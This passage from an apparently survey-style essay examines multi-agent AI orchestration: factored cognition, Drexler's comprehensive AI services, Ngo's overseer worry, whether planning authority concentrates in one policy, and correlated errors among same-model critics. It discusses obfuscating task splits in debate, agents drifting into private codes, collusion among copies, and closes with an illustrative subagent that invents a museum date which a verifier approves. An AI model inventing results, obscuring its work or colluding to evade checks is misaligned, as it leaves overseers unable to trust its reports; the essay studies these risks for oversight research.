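An orchestrator rewarded this way decomposes tasks as the factored cognition hypothesis requires, but nobody has approved its steps. If a confusing way of splitting a task raises the score, training reinforces it.

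The last row of the table favours the orchestrator. Iterated amplification discards its decomposition tree, and Christiano and colleagues expect the trained model to solve problems in ways that generally don't mirror that tree. A swarm leaves a trace containing the actual briefs and reports, so people can at least inspect how it divided the work on a given task.

Some of the newer training methods fall between the two columns. LEAD-RL has a judge label each subagent's report, and Context-Folding penalises a branch that leaves its assignment. Both supervise the subagent's work, but neither checks whether a person could follow how the orchestrator split the task.

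### A million steps without an error

The most striking support for the capability premise comes from a puzzle, though splitting tasks into steps had already helped much older models. EleutherAI, a research group, found that GPT-3 got 15% of simple nested sums right when it answered directly and 66% when it worked in steps. With three levels of nesting, step-by-step accuracy fell to 17%, because a single mistake made the final answer wrong.

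*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) dealt with those mistakes by voting on every step. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves (2²⁰ − 1). The researchers gave each move to a fresh call of GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model. Each call received the current position, the previous move and the general strategy, and returned one move and the new position.

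For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one of them was three votes ahead of every other. It threw out any answer that was badly formatted or ran past 750 tokens, since these were signs that the model had become confused. If a single answer is right with probability p, and the worst case is one rival wrong answer, a lead of k votes gets all s moves right with probability

P = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

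The model made roughly one error per thousand moves. Without voting, its chance of getting through a million moves would be practically zero. Requiring a lead of two votes raises it to about 35%, and a lead of three to 99.9%. The real run made no errors, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

This is strong evidence that workers with very little context can carry out an enormous task reliably, but weak evidence that hard thinking can be split into small steps. Meyerson and colleagues chose the size of the steps in advance and put the winning strategy in every prompt, so the hard thinking was already done. They distinguish execution, which they tested, from insight, which includes finding the strategy. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can decompose this way. In a preliminary extension, agents also proposed and voted on the splits, with promising results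 on multiplying large numbers.

The formula also assumes that the right answer is the most likely one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026; unrelated to LEAD-RL) tested this on a puzzle about swapping two rows of checkers. The errors clustered on a few hard moves, where the models were wrong more than half the time. If p, the chance that a vote is correct, is 0.4, requiring a lead of three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time, so extra votes reduce accuracy. With OpenAI's o4-mini, voting on isolated moves solved 76% of puzzles of 143 moves but failed on puzzles of 195 moves.

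A worker who sees only the current position also can't tell that an earlier move was wrong, so later workers never correct it. Pushkin and Abbé had the model look eight moves ahead whenever its first answers disagreed, which made the consequences of a bad move easier to detect. With this change, the model solved 76% of the 195-move puzzles. The improvement came from giving each worker a wider view of the problem, which meant no longer dividing it into the smallest possible pieces.

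### Whether learned briefs stay readable

Before relying on people to check each piece, one would want to know whether an orchestrator's splits and briefs stay readable and faithful as outcome training continues. That is, a person should be able to follow them, and they should state what the orchestrator is really asking for and why. No study found so far measures this directly. Zhang's survey lists fewer methods for training individual messages than for any other area, and its three reinforcement-learning methods for deciding what agents communicate aim to improve the team's results.

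*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) reviews older experiments in which agents trained together developed their own codes, and concludes that readable communication is not automatically stable when training rewards joint performance. LatentMAS, a method in Zhang's survey, has agents exchange continuous internal signals instead of text, and it improved results by 14.6% without any training. But text is still the usual medium, partly because developers value its transparency, according to *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026).

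Freezing the subagents probably helps keep the orchestrator's instructions readable. A frozen model learned from ordinary language, so it would do worse work if the orchestrator drifted into a private shorthand. This protection is gone when one policy learns both roles, as in WideSeek-R1, because the subagents can learn the shorthand along with the orchestrator.

A readable brief can still leave out information the recipient needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) gives the example of two agents who each know the type of one connector and have to predict whether the two fit. If each tells the other only that it thinks a match is 50% likely, both messages are clear and honest, but neither agent learns anything because neither message includes the connector type the other agent needs.

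The way a task is split can prevent checking. In recursive debate, a proposed method of supervision, two AI systems argue before a human judge. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into subclaims so hard that the opponent can't find the false one, even when both know that one exists. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues note in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) that this problem arose naturally in earlier experiments. An orchestrator has no opponent to mislead, but rewarding it for the outcome gives it no reason to avoid such splits.

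### Aligned workers and what they add up to

In iterated amplification, the workers are supposed to be trustworthy because they imitate a person giving short answers. That argument doesn't carry over to a swarm's subagents, which are general models shaped by whatever training they had before. Meyerson and colleagues argue instead that a small model that sees only one tiny step has little knowledge of the world and little influence on it, and that several independent copies working on the same step would find it hard to collude. This argument fits a K2.5 subagent, which could take up to 100 steps on BrowseComp, less well than it fits a worker that moves one disk.

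A team of subagents can also fail when each one does its job. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal displaces the task it was meant to serve. For example, a subagent told to verify an answer might keep verifying long after the team has what it needs. Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026), in *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, point out that capable models can interpret the same message as different tasks, so a diligent subagent with a clear brief may still do the wrong work. Besides these coordination failures, there is evidence that agents can misbehave as a team even if they behave well alone.

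### Paying for checkable work

Defenders of factored cognition can reply that developers need not reward only the outcome. Training could also reward a split for being easy to check. This has some precedent in mathematics, where OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* found that a reward model trained on individual steps was much more reliable, though nobody knew then how far this would extend to other subjects. An overseer could also reward the process by approving each brief before anyone sees the result. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* gives the general idea a newer name, "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval" (MONA).

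Research on single models gives the clearest measurement of how much accuracy is lost when reasoning is made checkable. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write solutions that a smaller model could check. People with limited time then became better at checking its honest solutions, but worse at catching solutions from a version trained to be wrong and convincing. The checkable model solved about 60% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 80% for one trained only to be right, a loss known as the legibility tax.

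In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoided the tax by training one model to solve the problems and a second to rewrite the solutions in a form that a small model could check. The pair scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while a single model trained to do both scored 22.3%. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to follow.

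This probably wouldn't work for an orchestrator. Kim and Lee count a rewrite as faithful if it reaches the same answer, whether or not it reflects how the solver got there. A clear account of a swarm's run, written afterwards, could pass that test even if the briefs that guided the work were hard to follow. Making the actual division of work checkable would require applying the reward to the briefs, which would bring back the conflict between being right and being clear.

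Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a debate whose rules reward breaking claims into checkable parts. One system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover must then pick a subclaim and show that its estimate is too high or that it is too low. If the prover has hidden a flaw so well that neither side can find it, the estimator can give low probabilities to all the subclaims, and the prover has no reliable way to show that any of them is wrong. Under the paper's assumptions, an honest estimator wins on average with about as much computation as its opponent.

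However, the method rejects some correct arguments because it accepts only stable ones, where small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims make little difference to the conclusion. Suppose a conclusion needs 100 independent subclaims to be true. If each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99% likely, it is about 37% likely. People can rarely tell 99% from 99.9%, so the method would reject the argument even if every subclaim were true. The result is a theorem, and applying it to a working orchestrator would require running the debate as well as doing the task.

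A developer who takes any of these measures competes with others who don't. Ought anticipated this pressure in 2022, when it wrote that end-to-end training can almost always improve a system by any single measure. It hoped that a process-based system could protect itself if one part reviewed proposed changes and rejected those that blurred another part's role. But it conceded that this would work only within individual systems, and only if there was a fairly sharp line between parts that have a clear role and parts that don't.

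## Comprehensive AI services: the hope that capability would stay in bounded parts

Factored cognition was meant to make an AI system safer by keeping its reasoning easy to check. Comprehensive AI services, a proposal from the same period, relied instead on limiting what each part of the system is for. Drexler (2019) set out the proposal in *Reframing Superintelligence*, written at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Much of the writing on AI risk at the time imagined a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent that could do almost anything, improve itself and pursue goals far into the future. Drexler argued that many separate services could supply the same range of abilities, leaving people little reason to build such an agent.

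### A translator with no plans

A service is a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program. Drexler's favourite example is translation. A system may need to know about chemistry, sport and human motives to translate well, but its task ends when it returns the sentence. Acquiring more computers or trying to avoid being switched off would only waste its resources. But for an agent whose goal has no set end, almost any such goal is easier to reach with more money, more computing power and a guarantee of staying switched on.

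Training should strengthen the limit, because if developers reward both quality and efficiency, computation spent on anything other than the task lowers the score. Drexler writes that the optimised parts of an AI development system would "have no spare time to daydream about world domination".

The collection becomes comprehensive because one of its services develops new services. When somebody wants a task automated for the first time, this service can train a new system or combine existing ones, as Rohin Shah explains in a summary also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. The collection could then do any task, though no single service could do them all.

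Each request also has to reach the right service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services as vectors (long lists of numbers), arranged so that a service lies close to the tasks it can do. For a request q and a service k, a common measure of closeness is

similarity(q, k) = (q · k) / (‖q‖ ‖k‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and usually near 0 when they are unrelated. Drexler compares services to tiles, with broader services covering larger areas. A request that falls in a gap between tiles goes to the development service.

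### Forecast and recommendation

Drexler says that his model is both descriptive and prescriptive. He forecasts that developers will keep building separate systems and combining them, as they did in 2019, and will automate more and more tasks this way, including AI research. Services would reach superhuman breadth before anyone built an AGI agent, and by then such an agent would add little value.

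Drexler recommended that developers keep to this pattern on purpose. They could test each part separately, restrict the information it gets, and have independent systems criticise its proposals. He was glad that the forecast and the recommendation coincided, because developers more readily adopt safety measures that suit what they are already doing. If the forecast is wrong, the recommendation may still be good advice, but developers would have to give something up to follow it.

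He did not think services were safe by default, because they could help people do harm or interact in ways that amount to an agent nobody intended. He also expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others prevented it. In a later post, quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

### Why agents might win anyway

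Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues against a related idea, Holden Karnofsky's "tool AI". A tool AI works out the best action and shows it to a person, who decides whether to take it. Google Maps does this with routes.

One of Gwern's objections is economic. If a person takes up a fraction h of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. A trading program that spends half its time waiting for a human can at most double its speed. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and programs play as teams, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later the humans picked from the program's suggestions, and by about 2007 human errors, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

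Gwern also argues that agency makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to examine, how long to compute and which outside resources to use will learn and infer better than one that can't. It can always decline to act, so with enough experience to learn when acting is unhelpful, it should do at least as well as a tool. Learned orchestration fits this argument well. A model often starts a subagent to get information, and Kimi K2.5 learned when to do so through reinforcement learning.

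This is a weaker objection to services than to tools, because Drexler's services can include agents. A subagent that chooses its own searches for twenty museums has the kind of agency Gwern describes, but it still stops when its task is done. Gwern's second argument supports giving a system agency within a task, but not goals that outlast the task.

On keeping people in charge, Drexler separates tactical decisions, where speed can be critical, from strategic ones, where quality matters more. A system that could make an excellent strategic decision could also suggest several excellent options, and a person in a hurry could pick one quickly. Suppose a swarm works for 20 hours and a person spends one hour choosing between its plans. Removing the person would save less than 5% of the time. But approving 200 briefs at five minutes each would add almost 17 hours, and the pressure to drop the approvals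 would be strong. So it is probably practical for people to keep choosing the plan, but not to approve every delegation. The chess example is still a problem for Drexler, since choosing between options is useful only as long as the person can tell which is better.

### Ngo's overseer

Ngo (2019) wrote *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* after several conversations with Drexler. He was sympathetic to part of the forecast, that services could replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. His main objection was that more powerful services are harder to make safe individually, while weaker ones are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

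He argued that some tasks can't be split between services. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which kept changing as he wrote, so he couldn't see how one service could understand the ideas while another wrote about them. He didn't object to modules in general, but he expected that ones with roles people had specified, or could even understand, would be less competitive than ones that training had shaped freely. He also pointed out that people use most of the same mental faculties for most tasks, so it would probably be more efficient to build those faculties once, in a single system that learns new tasks quickly.

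Ngo's most relevant worry is about the service that combines the others, which he calls an overseer. It would need a broad understanding of the world and might have to work for arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to pursue them. Drexler's report does include a service that coordinates the others and gives users a single interface to them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of bounded services too, in which case they would disagree about whether such an overseer could compete.

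Ngo reports that Drexler agreed with him about one danger. Companies may take people out of one decision after another for efficiency, until a consolidated system is running the business with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler considered this more relevant than other threats.

### Short lives and narrow briefs

Subagents are short-lived, much as Drexler described. He criticised the assumption that AI systems would exist continuously, as organisms do, when programs can start them on demand. AOrchestra's subagents, for instance, each last for a single task. Their weights don't change while they work, so any lasting improvement comes from later training on many runs at once. Drexler correctly expected this, and compared it to self-driving cars, which send their experience to a central development process and receive better software in return.

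A subagent stays on its task for different reasons, though. A translation system in 2019 could only translate, but a subagent told to translate runs on a model that can also write code or plan a research project. Its brief, tools and step limit keep it on the task. The harness can enforce the limits on tools and steps but not the brief, so much of the boundary now depends on the model following its instructions.

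The pressure towards efficiency is also less reliable than Drexler assumed. Under PARL, a subagent that strays from its task lowers the orchestrator's reward only if it delays the answer or makes it worse. ToolOrchestra, which rewards cheaper and faster successes, is closer to the optimisation he had in mind.

### One model in every role

Drexler expected translation, theorem proving, aircraft design and military strategy to come from "substantially distinct computational systems". He noted that learning transferred badly even between similar video games, and thought it implausible that training one system by reinforcement learning would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving. He found it "difficult to imagine what 'single-system generalization' could even mean" for the full range of human knowledge.

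This forecast failed for research, coding and the other work that agents do mainly through text. Developers now train one model on very broad data and use it for nearly everything. K2.5's subagents differ only in their instructions, and WideSeek-R1 uses one policy in every role. Developers merged even Kimi K3's specialised teachers into one model, which is roughly what one would expect from Ngo's point about shared faculties.

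Prompting a general model has thus become a third way to create a service, besides training a new system and combining existing ones. It takes a paragraph of text and a tool call. Drexler's development service was supposed to design, build and test each product before releasing it, and he counted that testing among the main safety advantages of comprehensive AI services. Nobody tests a newly briefed subagent before it starts work, although the developer of the underlying model will have tested that model.

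Running every role on one policy also weakens his argument about collusion. Drexler thought people could get trustworthy answers from systems they did not trust individually, by having different systems propose and criticise, under conditions that make it hard for them to deceive people together. A swarm running on one policy meets some of his conditions:

| Drexler's condition | In a swarm running on one policy |
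|---|---|
| There are many actors | Often met, with up to 300 subagents in Kimi K2.6 |
| A single defector can spoil the collusion | Met only if somebody acts on a dissenting report |
| The actors have different histories and objectives | Not met, since they share their weights and often their reward |
| Each actor decides once, mostly unobserved by the others | Roughly met by subagents with separate contexts, but not by the orchestrator |
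| The actors know little in common about their situation | Partly met, since each sees only its own brief |

Diversity, the condition he relied on for independent criticism, is the one that fails outright. Copies tend to make the same choices, as some of the s³ maze teams did at their first junction, so they can be poor critics of each other even without anything like collusion.

### Different models, and markets between them

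Systems that send work to different models fit Drexler's picture better. He described a translation network in which a managing component passed fragments of sentences to a few small "experts" chosen from thousands, and he expected reinforcement learning to train managers as well as workers. The Conductor does something similar with whole models. But the workers in these systems are all general models with somewhat different strengths, and in Cursor's mixed swarms, the planners and workers differed mainly in price.

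*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al., December 2025) presents a later version of the idea. It argues that general capability may first appear as "patchwork AGI", a network of agents with complementary skills and tools in which no single agent is general. Drexler presented a collection of services mainly as a safer alternative to an AGI agent, but this paper treats the collection as a possible AGI that needs its own safeguards, because developers who test and align each agent separately could miss what the group can do.

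Their main safeguard is a sandbox economy, a virtual market where agents deal with each other under human-designed rules. The market can be sealed off from the outside world or allow limited exchange with it. Records allow transactions to be audited, agents build up reputations, and overseers watch for risks that arise from the group. An agent that kept returning wrong founding dates for museums would presumably lose work to more careful ones.

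This is much better suited to agents with different owners, like those in Moonshot's Claw Groups, than to a swarm inside one company's harness. A subagent that lasts for one task has no time to earn a reputation. A reputation could attach to the underlying model instead, but if every subagent runs on the same model, the orchestrator can't use that reputation to choose between them. Auditing the records would still be useful in both cases.

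There is little evidence so far for the patchwork itself. On LiveCodeBench, the Conductor beat its best worker by only one point, which is far from a group showing general capability that its members lack.

### Whether the orchestrator is a bounded service

It is not yet clear whether the part that coordinates the others will stay bounded, but the orchestrators that researchers have described in detail support Drexler's view more than Ngo's. K2.5's orchestrator worked within a step limit, and its training rewarded nothing that happened after an attempt ended. A system can evidently learn to direct a hundred subagents without having a goal that lasts beyond the task.

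But tasks are getting longer, and Ngo's concern was about an overseer that must carry out and monitor plans over long periods. Devin can already manage other Devins on work that lasts a week. That work still counts as bounded because it has an end, but it leaves far more room for unplanned decisions than translating a sentence does. Drexler's definition doesn't set a task size beyond which the limit stops providing much safety.

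It is also unclear whether people will keep the strategic decisions, as Drexler forecast. In OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run, people chose the problems and moved agents between them, much as he expected. A company could instead give an orchestrator a goal with no end date and let it decide when to start subagents. The system as a whole would then be the kind of agent Drexler hoped nobody would need, even if every subagent were short-lived and narrowly briefed.

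## Does planning authority gather in one policy?

An orchestrator can stay within a bounded task and still hold most of the power over how the task gets done. The claim that learned orchestration concentrates planning authority can mean at least four things:

- One context holds the plan, so a single agent decides how to split the work and the others see only their parts.
- One set of weights fills every role, so the planner, workers and critics are all copies of one model.
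- One agent judges when the work is done.
- One agent hands out tools and permissions, so the others can do only what it allows.

A system can concentrate authority in one of these ways and spread it in another. An s³ team runs on one set of weights, but no agent in it holds the plan. The Conductor writes the whole plan, but its workers are other companies' models. *Worse Together* (2026) separates planning from permissions in a test where four research teams, each with its own AI assistant, share a computing budget. A lead agent plans for all four teams. In one version, only the lead can scale jobs, cancel them or change the billing. In the other, it can only advise, and the assistants can ignore its plan.

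*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that comes closest to all four, a group of agents organized like a small company. A chief executive agent hires up to eight specialists, writes their job descriptions, chooses their tools and can fire them. Its final message ends the run. All the agents share the weights of one model with 120 billion parameters, and training gives the same credit to everything they write.

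### Who makes each decision

The table covers the five orchestration decisions for one example of each design. "Policy" means that a model makes the decision during the run, whether or not it was trained to.

| Decision | Fixed roles (ChatDev) | Frozen subagents (Kimi K2.5) | One policy in all roles (Avalon-M1) | Small planner (Conductor) | Leaderless team (s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to start a subagent | Programmer | Policy, or a user's written rule | Policy, up to a cap in the harness | Policy, but it must use at least one worker | Programmer |
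| Whom to delegate to | Programmer | Policy writes the role, programmer picks the model | Policy | Policy, from the programmer's list | Policy (each agent picks its own work) |
| How to communicate | Programmer sets the format, policy writes the messages | Policy writes the brief, harness allows one report | Policy | Policy | Policy |
| How to combine results | Programmer | Policy | Policy | The last worker's policy | Policy, or the user if answers differ |
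| When to stop | Policy, up to a cap in the harness | Policy, up to a step limit in the harness | Policy, up to a time limit in the harness | Policy, before the work starts | Policy, up to a token limit in the harness |

The bottom left cell may be unexpected, but models had some control over stopping before anyone trained an orchestrator. ChatDev's agents ended each subtask by agreeing that it was finished. An orchestrator moves that decision from several pairs of agents to a single agent.

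The Conductor has less control over the result than its plan suggests, because the last worker writes the final answer. The last worker also writes the final answer in COLLATOR, Chen and colleagues' method. A planner like this can't correct a bad answer unless it gets another turn.

Jha and colleagues set the number of agents in advance, so the leaderless team can't decide its own size. In a team of four, one agent can go idle if three would do the job better, but no agent can add a fifth.

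Some cells also overstate the policy's freedom. Avalon-M1's chief executive chooses how many specialists to hire, but Zarov and colleagues penalised it during training for hiring fewer than the cap allowed, because they wanted the model to practise working in an organisation. Like Moonshot's bonus for starting subagents, this penalty means the programmers partly decided whether the model delegates, even though the model makes that choice during the run.

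### What pulls planning together

In designs with an orchestrator, one policy now decides how to split the task, writes the briefs and reads all the reports. It is often the only agent that sees both the user's request and the results. A subagent in Kimi's swarm works from a role and a brief that the orchestrator wrote, so if the brief misstates the user's request, the subagent cannot check it against the original.

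In Mollick's brainstorming runs from October 2026, Codex itself chose to start three agents, and then thirteen once he had sketched some teams. But Mollick had given it permission by selecting the Ultra mode, which tells the model that it can delegate.

Giving all the decisions to one policy also makes technical sense because they depend on each other. Liu and Xiong (2026), in *Learning Multi-Agent Orchestration*, trained an orchestrator that could call workers such as an evidence finder, which retrieves relevant passages, and an analyst. Using the analyst alone lowered scores on every benchmark, but using it after the evidence finder raised them. A version of their method that credited each decision separately never learned to call the analyst. On two programming benchmarks, this version scored 17 and 7 points lower than the one that also credited pairs of decisions. If a programmer controlled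 one decision in such a pair and the policy controlled the other, they might miss the combination because each could change only one decision. *MAS-Orchestra*, as *E³-Orch* describes it, combines the most decisions, since its orchestrator chooses how to split the task, which agents to use, their dependencies and the flow of information in a single step.

Training can concentrate the work as well as the planning. *Multi-Agent Collaboration via Evolving Orchestration* (2025) reports that as its orchestrator learned, communication concentrated around a few "hub" agents that it used repeatedly. Zhang describes a harmful version, in which an orchestrator sends nearly everything to one subagent that is only slightly better than the rest, and says he found no general fix.

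Concentrating planning authority in one agent can also remove a planner that adds nothing. *Evolve Together, Fall into Place* (2026) describes a team that began with a weak planning agent in charge, passing subtasks to a strong web agent. The team needed 46.8 model calls on average, compared with 22.6 for the strong agent alone. When the agents competed for the leading role, the web agent won it and did the work alone. But competition doesn't reliably select the agent best able to lead. On a different benchmark, it put a weak agent in charge and the score fell from 21.5 to 15.1.

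### A chief executive who relies on a lead engineer

Avalon-M1 shows that training can also spread planning among agents. Early in training, every specialist usually reported directly to the chief executive, but later the chief executive increasingly hired a lead engineer who built the first version of a program for others to extend. In 15 environments where teams build software from scratch, lead engineers rose from about 1% of hires to 11%.

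When a team had a lead, the chief executive read the lead's trace 25 times as often as those of the other specialists. It inspected those specialists 89% less than comparable ones in teams without a lead. The specialists also turned to the lead, which was the most contacted agent in 78% of the teams. Yet the lead mainly did building work and spent only 6.5% of its tool calls on coordination, compared with 31% for the other specialists.

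So the chief executive kept the power to hire, fire and stop, but got much of its knowledge of the work from one specialist. If the lead misunderstood the program, the chief executive could probably make a bad decision without noticing. Authority had become less concentrated in the first sense, because the plan now depended on two contexts, but was unchanged in the second, since both agents ran on the same weights.

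The harness made this possible by letting every agent read every other agent's full trace. So whether only one agent has the full picture depends heavily on what the programmers let the others read.

### What stays outside the policy

The strongest argument against concentration is that the harness sets limits that the policy can't change. Zhang expresses this as a condition on every action a:

a ∈ A_harness

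The policy can only choose from the actions that the harness offers. Training may change which ones it chooses, but doesn't add new ones. Avalon-M1's harness blocks the chief executive from hiring a ninth specialist and ends the run when time is up. Kimi's delegation tools have no field for giving a subagent extra tools, so the orchestrator can't grant permissions that way.

But programmers can give these powers to the orchestrator. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes PORCHESTRA, in which the orchestrator sets each subagent's goal, context, tools and step budget, and can change all four while the subagent is working. The harness still carries out the changes, but the policy determines what each subagent may do.

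The same system lets a subagent pause when its goal is unclear or it lacks a tool, explain the problem with evidence and ask for a change, without losing the work it has done. In most other systems it would have to continue until it finished or ran out of steps. Feng and colleagues report that this improved task success by an average of 9.1% over the strongest rival on three benchmarks. The requests give the orchestrator better information, but it still decides whether to grant them, so planning authority does not shift to the subagents.

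Subagents can also misread a brief or refuse it. In one of Zarov and colleagues' safety tests, at least 99% of the agents playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report, at every stage of training. Such refusals limit what an orchestrator can get done. Misreadings make the orchestrator's control less reliable but give nobody else control over the plan, so they are a weak safeguard.

A central planner may also lower performance. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, compared teams of ten agents that shared a forum with teams in which one agent assigned the work and collected the reports. The managed teams did worse on all three tasks, and worse even than independent agents. On one task, tracing the source of groundwater contamination, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4 and the average forum team 76.5. Workers had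 to wait for the manager and could share findings only through it. Nobody had trained this manager to delegate, so one trained to do so might do better, but it would face the same bottleneck.

The harness only partly protects users, because they mostly don't control it either. They can choose a mode, describe the teams they want or write standing rules, but they do nearly all of this before the work starts. Zhang notes Anthropic's warning that subagents make a workflow harder for users to understand and steer once it is under way. He found no paper that had trained a system to be easier to steer.

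### Training the decision to stop

In a May 2026 survey, Zhang found no method that trained the decision to stop. In the systems he reviewed, a run ended when an outside check accepted the answer or when it reached a fixed limit. Rewarding the final answer can still influence when an orchestrator stops, but it doesn't directly target that decision. Zhang suggested adding a stop action and penalizing the orchestrator for each further step.

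Several later methods do something like this. Liu and Xiong's orchestrator, from November 2026, chooses at each turn between calling another worker and stopping. Training maximises the expected value of

R − λ · Σ c

where R is the score for the final answer, c is the cost of each call and λ is the price the programmers put on cost. Another call is worth making only if it is likely to raise the score by more than it costs. Liu and Xiong measure cost in units of 32,768 tokens. With λ at 1, a call that uses 3,277 tokens costs 0.1, so it has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. With λ at 0.076, the value they used for their main system, the same call has to add only about 0.8 points.

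Raising λ from 0.076 to 1 cut the tokens in a typical run from 5,100–11,500 to 1,000–5,600, depending on the benchmark. Some of this reduction may come from choosing workers that use fewer tokens instead of stopping sooner. The orchestrator decides when to stop, but the programmers largely determine that decision by setting λ. They also capped a run at five decisions, compared with the 1,500 steps of a K2.5 swarm.

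*PFedMA* (2026) likewise gives its orchestrator a termination action and charges for calling agents. *Learning Latency-Aware Orchestration for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead gives the decision to a small separate model, which estimates

Δₖ = Rₖ − R_N

where Rₖ is the reward for stopping at point k and R_N is the reward for letting every planned step run. A positive value favours stopping. During training the system carries out every step of the plan and then calculates what it would have earned by stopping at each earlier point. This avoids much of the trouble with learning when to start a subagent, because a full run already contains all the shorter ones. At least in this design, the policy that plans the work isn't the one that decides it is finished.

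Avalon-M1's chief executive can also end a run, but its training provides little incentive to do so early, because two runs that earn the same total before the deadline get the same reward even if one finishes an hour sooner. The deadline encourages the agents to work in parallel, but it doesn't establish whether the chief executive can identify when more work would be pointless.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

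Copies of a model that share weights are likely to share blind spots, because they learned the same things in the same way. This is a different problem from central planning, since two copies can still hold different plans if they have seen different material, as Avalon-M1's chief executive and lead engineer do. If a designer assigns one copy to write an answer and another to criticise it, the critic's opinion is not independent of the writer's.

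Studies find that even different models' errors overlap a great deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Agreement was substantially higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. It was also higher among more accurate models, so a more accurate critic isn't necessarily more independent.

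Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 judges and a correlation ρ of 0.21, this gives 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5 independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models from seven families was worth only 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes on questions about whether one statement follows from another, and it did not meaningfully beat its best member. Some of this overlap may come from ambiguous questions.

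The effect on a critic is easy to calculate. Suppose a worker and a critic each misjudge 20% of cases. The chance that both misjudge the same case is

p² + ρ · p(1 − p)

where p is 0.2. If their errors are independent, 4% of cases get past both of them, so the critic catches four out of five of the worker's mistakes. With Hossain and colleagues' correlation of 0.21, 7.4% get past. If copies of one model had a correlation of 0.6, which is an invented figure, 13.6% would get past and the critic would catch only about a third of the mistakes.

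None of these panels consisted of exact copies, so the correlation for an orchestrator's own copies could be quite different. In the s³ maze teams, copies crowded through the same door, which shows that they made similar choices but doesn't show whether their errors were also similar. Contact between copies may make them even more alike. In Wang and colleagues' forum teams, agents agreed with a named teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed.

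Separately, a critic may favour its own output. It might notice a weakness but forgive it because the text resembles what it would have written. The correlation figures can't show whether this happens because they measure shared mistakes but not their causes.

A critic running the same policy as the worker can still be useful, because a copy with a fresh context has a good chance of noticing a careless slip or something the worker lost track of in a crowded context. Avalon-M1's agents seem to have learned to use such critics. During training, the share of runs with at least one review of a teammate's work rose from 40% to 67%, and the share of hires in reviewing roles rose from 13% to 26%. The agents had a reason to review honestly, because their shared reward came from the task and not from the reviewer's approval. These figures don't show how many mistakes the reviews caught.

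The same-policy critic is weakest where the model is consistently wrong. Suppose the model working on the museum list takes "founded" to mean the year a museum opened, when the user wanted the year of its charter. A subagent enters the opening year, and a copy of the model finds the same year on the museum's website and approves the entry, so the check only increases confidence in a wrong date. PORCHESTRA's training has a similar weakness, because when a subagent complains, the model that wrote the brief also judges whether the brief was at fault. However, it judges after seeing what happened, which may reveal a problem it missed when writing the brief.

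A designer can make a critic more independent by giving it evidence that doesn't come from the model, such as a program's test results. A critic from another developer should also help, though perhaps less than hoped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster kind of judge, and found that the two kinds still made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident mistakes. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing judges on a small set of examples with trusted answers, to find the mistakes they share before relying on their agreement. For a swarm, this would mean giving the critic some work with known errors and counting how many it finds.

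## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Failure attribution means identifying which agent caused a run to fail (agent level) and which step was decisive (step level). Researchers test a method by using it to pick one agent and one step in each failed run, then counting how often its picks match experts' labels.

Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because a run has fewer agents than steps. The first benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs in two sets. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) lists random-guessing scores on the two sets of 12% and 29% for the agent, and 4% and 19% for the step.

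### An invented date and a verifier that misses it

Suppose one of the museum subagents can't find a founding date and makes one up:

1. The orchestrator gives a subagent twenty museums to look up.
2. The subagent finds nineteen dates and invents the last one, 1891. The true date, 1887, is on a page it never opened.
3. The orchestrator asks a verifier to check every date against the museum's website.
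4. The verifier approves all twenty.
5. The orchestrator puts 1891 in the finished list.

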